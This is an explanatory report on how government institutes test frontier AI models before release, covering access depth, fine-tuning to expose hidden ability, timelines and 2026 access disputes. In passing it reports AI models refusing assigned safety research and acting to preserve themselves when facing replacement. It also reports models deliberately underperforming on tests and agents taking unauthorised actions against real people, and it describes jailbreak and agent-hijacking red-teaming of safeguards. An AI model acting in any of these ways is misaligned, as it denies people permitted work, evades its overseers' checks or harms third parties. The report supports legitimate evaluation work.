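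OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had not reached the main goal of having two organisations use enclaves to protect real assets. It has since reported reaching that goal with a proprietary model, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The US institute has also agreed to do research with OpenMined on tests that keep models and data confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

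The 2024 trial involved only asking a model questions. Fine-tuning in an enclave would be more useful to a government, because the government could keep its whole training set secret, but it would be harder. Training needs much more memory than answering questions, and the altered weights would have to stay inside the enclave until somebody deleted them. For a test in the next few months, a written promise about logs is a more realistic protection than an enclave.

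### How deep the access needs to be

Developers have good reason not to share their models' weights. A stolen copy can't be recalled, and whoever has it can strip out the safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A government institute that held the weights of several companies' models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The AI Security Institute announced on 1 October 2026 that it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and that work remained. Sharing weights with one government could also set a precedent for others.

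These arguments are much weaker against fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, where the weights remain. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from fine-tuning and other ways of changing a model as medium, the same as for ordinary queries, and the theft risk from reading a model's internals as high. They still consider changing the model the most dangerous type of access overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. That danger is greatest if other people then use the altered model. When testers train a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, the main remaining danger is that someone misuses the copy before then.

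The British officials who dropped the request for weights thought they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, which has several advantages. If a model explains in a chat how to do something dangerous, the government already knows about the danger and hardly needs to train the model to confirm it. Most people who might misuse a hosted model also have only a chat window or an ordinary customer account. And under a voluntary system, a modest request is more likely to succeed and less likely to damage relations with the company. But a low score in a chat can't show that the model lacks the ability being tested.

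Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". He said that gaining more confidence that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour would take far more resources. He did not specify which experiments only the companies could host, but they probably include training many variants of a model from different snapshots and comparing their internals, which would require the developer's hardware and staff as well as its weights. His view therefore supports working on the developer's premises, or having the developer do the training, more than it supports handing over a copy of the model.

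Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access lets outsiders catch dangerous abilities that querying misses and check a company's claims for themselves. More documents can't make up for shallow access, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find without looking inside the model. Developers can limit the risks with temporary accounts, legal agreements and interfaces that never release the weights. However, the evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from openly published models, and setting up this access takes company staff time. Close collaboration can help even without the weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with the two institutes uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests would have.

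For most tests of ability, it makes sense to ask for fine-tuning on the developer's servers, starting from a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, recommends fine-tuning access wherever ordinary users can fine-tune the model. A developer that plans to sell fine-tuning will find it hard to explain why a government tester can't use it first. Asking for the weights is rarely worth the argument unless the test needs classified data or methods that the developer can't provide.

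### A worked request

Suppose an institute suspects that a model scores lower than it could on questions about failed laboratory experiments. In its request, the institute asks for training sets of different sizes, because a model that is holding back should need fewer examples to improve than one that has to learn the subject. It also asks for a control run on unrelated examples, to show how much training of any kind changes the score. The numbers in the request are only illustrations. Several security terms, such as an isolated environment and logins that expire, follow recommendations by Hurel and colleagues.

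> We would like to fine-tune the helpful-only version of your next model on your servers for 20 working days before release, to find out whether its score on our laboratory troubleshooting test understates its ability. We will upload 2,000 questions with worked answers, and 2,000 unrelated examples for a control run. The questions deal with harmless organisms and contain nothing classified. We will keep another 400 questions for testing, and nobody may train on them. We need up to six runs: one each with 50, 500 and 2,000 of our worked answers, a repeat of the largest, the control, and a spare in case one fails. Please use the same snapshot of the model throughout, and tell us how it differs from the release version and what training method and settings you used. Please do not screen the training data, and switch off the input and output filters when we query the trained models. Please also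 keep those models in an isolated environment that only our accounts can reach. Your staff will not read our data, prompts or outputs without our written permission. You may log when our accounts connect and how much computing and data they use, but not the content. We will not use the outputs to train other models or try to work out your model's design. Either of us may say publicly that we fine-tuned the model, and by what method. Our logins will expire on the last day. Within five working days, please delete our data, the trained models and all backups of them, and confirm this in writing. If you cannot offer this, we would accept training by your engineers to the same specification. Two named engineers could then see the training data, but not the 400 test questions, and we would query the trained models ourselves.

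## What access and time testers have had

Developers gave the two institutes deeper access in 2025 than in 2024, but rarely said how many days it lasted. No public account of these tests mentions an institute fine-tuning an unreleased model. These accounts are the institutes' reports, developers' writing about the work, and system cards, the reports developers publish about each model.

### The record, model by model

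In this table, "not reported" means that there appears to be no public account of the fact, not that it didn't happen.

| Model | Public release | Institute | Form of access | Time allowed | Did the institute train it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 2024 | UK | Near-final version | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Both | Queries to a pre-release version with built-in safeguards | "Limited period" | Not reported |
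| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Both | Queries to an early version without all its safeguards | "Limited period" | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | Both | Versions with no, some or all safeguards; helpful-only models; classifier scores | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | UK | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, the safety monitor's reasoning | From May, continuing | Not reported |
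| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | US | Early access, then the released product | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | UK | As for ChatGPT Agent | From May, continuing | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK | Queries to a late snapshot | A week at most | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK | Pre-release snapshot, run as a coding agent | Not reported | Not reported |
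| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026, limited release | UK | Pre-release version, then a newer one | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | UK | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | UK | Open internet access, some safety filters off | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The table covers only a small part of the American work. NIST said that by May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That count includes tests done after release, and NIST did not list the models.

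GPT-6 Astra's row is empty because neither institute appears to have published anything about testing it. Developers can also be brief about government tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both institutes had tested a version of o1 but leaves out the results.

### The joint tests of 2024

The UK institute tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the access must have been as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for this. Its description of its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal is better evidence, since it suggests that the UK institute may have had only a model that still refused. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had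 let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

The two institutes then tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described "a limited period of access" before release but did not give the number of days. They first ran trials on a set of development tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in the tests that might hold the model back. After fixing the prompts and test environments, they ran the full tests and reviewed the results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists question sets, agent tasks, expert probing and jailbreaks as their methods, but not fine-tuning.

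The institutes expected users to find better techniques than theirs after release, and thought a longer test with more resources would support firmer conclusions. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, which can make a model look weaker than it is.

A faulty snapshot, or saved copy of a model, can disrupt a short testing schedule, as happened with o1. OpenAI supplied an early version that made mistakes when it used tools and formatted its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adapted their agent software to recover from these errors and ran the full tests, but some problems remained, so they went back to the development tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again. The US institute's cyber test alone had 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 messages per attempt, so one full run of it on o1 could take up to 40,000 messages.

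Even then, the scores were hard to interpret. On the American cyber tasks, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, against 35% for the best of the older models. On the UK institute's easiest cyber tasks, it solved 79%, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. Either o1 was worse at those tasks or it was still having trouble using the tools. The UK institute had tried only one agent design and said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

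A short fine-tuning run on correctly formatted tool calls, taken from tasks unrelated to hacking, might have reduced the formatting errors without teaching the model how to attack computers. A higher cyber score afterwards would have suggested that the errors had made the model look less capable than it was. The institutes did not report trying this or asking to.

### What deeper access consisted of

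In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, the separate models that watch for misuse. If a monitor blocks one prompt and passes another, the monitor's reasoning may show why. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could probe one part of the system at a time, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

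The two teams met about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to what the testers found. The institute's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some of them by training its classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful text. OpenAI did not describe the institute training anything itself.

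The US institute used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A longer test before release might have found them sooner.

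Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, to test on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They used the helpful-only models to measure the models' abilities and to score how harmful an answer was. Anthropic also shared documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and exactly which requests it prohibited. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

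The testers could see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks any message scoring above 0.5, and three versions of an attack score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.55. An ordinary user sees only that all three were blocked, but a tester with the scores can tell that the third nearly worked. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

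The developers made the helpful-only and unprotected versions themselves. The models with "reduced or removed safeguards" that NIST described in 2026 also came from developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained how it made its helpful-only versions. A company could skip refusal training or train the refusals out of a finished model, and the second method may leave traces of the original refusals. Testers should ask which method the company used before treating a low score as a real limit on what the model can do.

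The UK institute's published work from late 2025 and 2026 gives even less detail about access. The institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the model often refused to do the research. Testers can't tell from a refusal what the model would have done if it had taken the task, so a less restricted version could have been useful here too.

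Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute described its first test of the model as "pre-deployment" and later received a newer snapshot. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May the newer snapshot had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks to attack. It finished one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Results from one snapshot can therefore be out of date within about a month, even when the model keeps its name.

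In other tests, the UK institute gave models open access to the internet and disabled some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In one of these tests, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Researchers counted 19 such actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards. An institute that wants to train refusals out of a model and then let it act as an agent should expect the developer to ask first how it will contain the model.

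### How long the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Charnock and colleagues write in a footnote that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, had "less than a week" for this test, but elsewhere they write that outside evaluators had one week.

The institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for seven days before its release. In a passage it wrote for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the institute said that it received the model on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released it on 29 September. That release date fits Fortune (2025), which reported on 6 October that the card and the model had come out together the previous week, and Engadget's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet*, which counted the launch among Anthropic's September releases.

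The institute also had to write up its findings in time for Anthropic to include them in the card. The testing must have taken less than a week, and five working days is a reasonable upper estimate. Anthropic acknowledged that both organisations had sent their summaries "on fairly short notice".

Five days was enough for the institute to make some useful comparisons. It found that when the model learned it would be replaced, the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4. In 16.6% of cases, the model also remarked, unprompted, that it was being tested, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The institute worked this quickly partly because it built on existing scenarios and an early version of a testing tool from Anthropic. It called the findings preliminary and had only begun to check them.

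In the same short period, Apollo found evidence that the model would underperform on purpose when it had clues that a high score would lead its developer to remove the ability. Testers would want to follow up this result by fine-tuning the model to see how much ability it was hiding, but with a few days left before release, they would hardly have had time to start.

### The institute's own timetable

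The UK institute had described how long tests should take a year earlier, in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It was piloting three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| 2, standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
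| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to the next, so a model that goes through all three could need well over a month of testing. The institute called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal to aim for.

By this standard, the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was long enough for Tier 1 tests, with barely enough time to check and report the results. If those tests had produced a worrying result on the Thursday, the institute could not have finished a Tier 2 test before the Monday release. The work with OpenAI that began in May was long enough for Tier 3, but the testers worked on a series of prototypes, and OpenAI did not say how long they had the final models.

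None of the tiers explicitly includes fine-tuning. It probably belongs in Tier 2 or above, because testers start adapting their methods to a particular model at Tier 2. The institute listed fine-tuning, such as training on question-and-answer sets, among the methods it used to explore what models can do. It did not say which models it had trained or whether any of them were closed or unreleased, so this is not evidence that a developer gave it fine-tuning access.

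The institute also suggested testing a model again when its developer starts offering fine-tuning to customers. A test that was adequate at launch may not cover what users can do with the model once they can fine-tune it.

### Twenty working days and thirty calendar days

Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Those four working weeks would be long enough for the first two of the UK institute's tiers and perhaps the start of the third. The UK institute had about a quarter of that time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

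The American figure of 30 days comes from President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners".

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If a developer spends three weeks trying out a model with a few chosen companies, the government could have had it for 51 days by the public release, but only if its access continues during those three weeks, which the order doesn't guarantee.

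The period applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model that raises biological concerns could still fall outside the framework. The order doesn't define access, and it sets conditions, including restrictions on use, that a developer could cite when refusing to allow fine-tuning. It refers only to the federal government, so it doesn't promise access to the US institute in particular.

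Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about the same as the European minimum. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Fourteen days would give testers ten working days, enough for a Tier 2 test if nothing went wrong.

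### Why developers prefer short tests

Companies keep testing short mainly because they want to sell a finished model before a rival releases something better, and each extra week of testing may lose them a week of sales. Their staff also have to set up the testers' accounts, answer their questions and supervise their access. Charnock and colleagues accept that these burdens are real, and that even a short test can give outsiders some assurance.

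Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release. If an institute receives it 20 working days early, the version it tests may be quite different from the one the public gets. Anthropic gave the institute a late snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant differences from the released model in the behaviour tested. If the institute had received a snapshot in August, it would have had more time, but the snapshot might have been less similar to the released model.

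OpenAI argues that ongoing work with an institute can go deeper than a single pre-launch test. This is convincing for safeguards, because the same classifiers may protect several models and testers learn the system over months. It is less convincing for a model's abilities, because a new model may be able to do things the last one couldn't, and someone has to test it before release to find out.

Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. They can find obvious problems, but a reassuring result is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

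A compromise is to split the time between two versions of the model. The developer could provide an early snapshot for three weeks, so that testers can prepare the training data, find faults and do most of the training runs. Testers could then have the near-final version for one week and repeat only the most important runs. This wouldn't delay the release if the developer already had a usable snapshot a month beforehand. The developer would have to support fine-tuning on both versions, but the testers would learn how much the model had changed.

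### A time budget for fine-tuning

The UK institute's exercise with models that hide their ability is the best available guide to the work involved. The blue team, which looked for hidden ability, spent 240 person-hours on five models. At eight hours a day, that is 7.5 working days for a team of four, or an average of 1.5 days per model. The team had built its tools beforehand, so a group starting from nothing would need much longer.

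The number of working days a fine-tuning test needs is roughly:

D = s + nd + w

Here, s is the time to set up and test the untrained model, n is the number of training runs, d is the time to train and test one version, and w is the time to read transcripts and write the report. The formula assumes the runs take place one after another. Suppose training happens overnight and the team tests each version at the blue team's pace, so d is 1.5 days. That is optimistic for a large model or a busy server. The other figures below are also assumptions, for a team of four with its data and tools ready.

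| | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and testing the untrained model | 1 day | 3 days |
| Training runs, with tests | 2 runs, 3 days | 6 runs, 9 days |
| Reading transcripts and writing up | 1 day | 3 days |
| Spare | None | 5 days |
| Total | 5 days | 20 days |

In one week, the team can train one version of the model on relevant examples and another on unrelated examples as a control. It can't also repeat the experiment or test whether 50 examples would have worked as well as 2,000, so it will struggle to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training. One faulty snapshot like o1's would use up the week.

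Four weeks is enough time to fine-tune the model on training sets of three sizes, repeat the run with the largest set, and do a control run and a spare run. That leaves five days to deal with a server failure or recheck a surprising result. If the developer changes the model in the third week, the team can retrain and retest it once or twice.

Four people have 160 working hours in a week, so it would take six to match the blue team's 240. Extra staff could read transcripts and grade answers, but they couldn't make a training run finish sooner or get the developer's engineers to reply on weekends.

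The team can do much of the work before access starts. It can write the training examples, set aside test questions and try the whole procedure on an open-weight model. It should also ask the developer for a small trial run on a model that is already public, to check that the data uploads correctly and that no filter rejects it. If the team discovers a rejected upload on the first morning of a one-week test, it could lose a fifth of its time.

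If a team has only a week and hasn't done this preparation, it should probably skip fine-tuning and test a helpful-only version with good tools and plenty of compute. It can ask to continue testing after release, as the institutes planned to do in 2024. Fine-tuning then would be too late to inform the launch, but it can still show whether the earlier score was too low.

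## When access is delayed, refused or withdrawn

The UK institute has gone without early access to some models since at least 2024. Developers have rarely explained why, and in September 2026 the White House also intervened.

### Early cases: the 2024 complaint and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that, shortly before the July 2024 general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report the developer's reasons. They thought a refusal would break the agreement reached at Bletchley, under which, according to the committee's chair, Greg Clark, developers would submit new models. The published Bletchley statement contains no such promise, so the finding that the institute lacked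 some models is better supported than the charge that developers broke an agreement.

Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025, the company later told TIME. But the institute had access to Gemini 3 before its release later that year.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations before launch but not to the UK institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

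Henry de Zoete, director of the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic described the model in its announcement as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

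Nobody has confirmed the reason for Anthropic's decision. British officials suspected that American companies were turning protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Some in the UK feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order had prompted the decision, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Anthropic's announcement refers to the US government, which makes some official influence likely. The institute's security incident that summer may also have contributed, since Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after it. That is a guess, and it would explain the decision only if Anthropic trusted the American testers' security more.

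In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The Commerce Department feared that users could get round the models' guardrails. Two weeks later it let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, and in July it lifted the controls on Fable 5. The UK institute was running Mythos 5 by late July, so it was not shut out for long.

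Like Britain, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to the newer model, Mythos 5.1, even though it had begun testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, TNW reported. This is more consistent with a general preference for American organisations than with a dispute with the UK institute.

The Financial Times called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to contradict this. It is safer to say that it was a first for Anthropic. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. It told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. It did not describe the form of access or say how long the test took. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as "critical", so American developers were not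 withholding every dangerous model from the institute.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

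It is less certain how the companies responded to the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier, and wrote that the institute would not get access to them. But Politico had reported only a request, which is weaker evidence than a refusal by either company.

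The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can fix their own systems first. It is a weaker reason to keep out a small team of government testers who query the model on the developer's servers, although the incident that summer had shown that such tests can go wrong.

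The official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that holding models back was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that was the policy, either American testers had finished testing GPT-6 Astra before the UK institute got it, or officials had made an exception.

The same office had already made a similar request in June, when it and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A White House request can therefore have much the same effect as an order, even without a law behind it.

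The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position on the UK institute. According to Butcher, the reversal followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

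Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the policy also led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days from that model's launch. The reversal removed an objection but did not oblige any company to share a model. There appears to be no public confirmation that the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

The institute has continued to test OpenAI's models. By early December, it had reported that two of them broke into a hardened simulation of a company network on their own, although nobody had built in a route for them to find (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). This does not establish whether the institute had access to either model before release.

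### The UK institute's own pause

UK AISI also paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in July 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Some of the agents were acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and says it contained it within about an hour.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before it resumed testing. It tightened its controls on internet access, which it had given the agents because a real attacker would have the same tools. Stricter controls make the tests safer but probably a little less realistic. The institute also began monitoring evaluations as they run, which should let staff stop a bad run early instead of finding it in the logs. It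 also reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments around them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, supported the work. The institute resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, but described the changes as a first phase.

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both launched during the pause. Even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in August, the institute could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on it without breaking its own pause. The Cabinet Office did not say which tests the institute had run on GPT-6 Astra.

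A pause of about two months is longer than any testing period that developers or governments have proposed. Testers who plan to fine-tune a model, particularly to remove its refusals, should therefore get their containment approved before access begins. They should also agree with the developer on what happens if either side has to stop, for example whether unused days carry over to a test after release.

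### Testing without early access

When a developer refuses early access, testers can wait and test the released model. One advantage of waiting is that they test the product people use, with its final safeguards. If the developer sells fine-tuning, testers can also train the model as customers, subject to the developer's terms and any screening of the training data.

Testers who have to wait until release lose the chance to influence the launch. If a four-week test starts on release day, the public will have had the model for four weeks by the time the results arrive. The developer can still repair a filter then, but it can't take back answers the model has already given or any weights it has published. Testers with ordinary accounts also can't use a helpful-only version or see the classifiers' scores, and the developer's systems may ban them for behaving like attackers. With a restricted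 model such as Mythos 5.1, they may not be able to get an account at all.

An institute can also test an earlier snapshot or the previous model, as ENISA did with Mythos 5. If the older version can do something dangerous, the newer one very likely can too, but a low score for the older version is weak evidence of what the newer one can do, as the UK institute's tests of two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

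An earlier version of the model is quite useful for preparing to fine-tune. Testers can use it to find mistakes in their training data and estimate how many examples they need. However, they will have to repeat the training on the new model, because an adapter is trained for one set of weights and may work badly or not at all on another.

Testers can also rely on the other country's results. This is realistic, since the two institutes shared results in 2024, but the receiving institute has no control over how hard the other one tried. Without knowing the methods, nobody can judge how far a low score understates the model's ability. The receiving institute should at least ask which snapshot the testers used, how many attempts and which tools they allowed, and whether they fine-tuned the model. It should also ask to read the transcripts.

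This would leave Britain relying on the smaller American institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that the UK institute had more overall capacity than the American one. Secrecy could also be a problem, because governments are least likely to share the results that matter most to national security.

An institute without access to a model might do better to ask an institute that has access to run the test for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. A British team could write a test in Inspect and send it to American colleagues who have the model. The British team would have to reveal its questions, and its training data if the test involved fine-tuning, to an allied government rather than to the developer.

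Some models don't justify a dispute over early access. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. A similar rule would help an institute decide when to press for early access and when to settle for testing after release.

### Whether access should stay voluntary

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it keeps developers cooperative. The most useful things the two institutes received in 2025, such as prototypes of safeguards and weekly meetings with engineers, would be hard to require by law. A company that resented the process could supply an ordinary account on the last permitted day and let its lawyers answer the testers' questions. On 1 October, the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry, according to Starks (2026) in *National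 cyber director*. His office had just asked two companies to limit their collaboration with an ally.

Critics reply that cooperation is worth little if it can stop at any time. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Brundage called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggest that it should also support British testing companies and do more research on problems such as identifying and tracing AI agents.

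Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects access to get worse. He argues that Washington increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes that depend on early access may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it regulated online speech less. His suggestion shows how access could become a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to testing.

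The critics are right that access is insecure when it depends on goodwill, but a British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would work against a developer that simply didn't want to take part. But if the US government told a developer not to share a model, the developer would probably obey and delay its British launch, much as Anthropic took two models offline in June. Lobbying between governments apparently restored access in October, and a standing agreement between the two countries might protect it better than a British law.

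A law also seems better suited to setting minimum access than to replacing cooperation. It could guarantee a number of working days, a helpful-only version of the model and permission to fine-tune, and leave prototypes and regular meetings to voluntary arrangements.

### Proposals to change the system

The British proposals of 2026 would do little for pre-release testing. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in September, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Jones. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Monitoring might involve access to models, but most of the models the institute wants to test come from American companies. Narayan planned to amend a separate cyber security bill to tighten the duty of critical infrastructure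 operators to report AI-related breaches, but this would not give testers access to any model. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to pursue common international safety standards when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. If the US agrees, that could help more with the conflict between governments.

In October, US Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote a letter urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter creates no duties. The administration had moved slightly in that direction a few days earlier, when its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

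Congress has three more detailed proposals before it: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

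In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If evaluators could use the model throughout the wait, even 60 days would give them twice as long as a four-week fine-tuning test needs, and the test would not delay a release that was due later anyway. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

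Putting evaluators inside companies would remove some practical obstacles to fine-tuning, because the weights could stay in the building and the engineers who know the model would be nearby. But evaluators would still need permission to train the model. None of the provisions described here settles by itself whether they would have it, which depends on how each text defines access and what it lets evaluators do.

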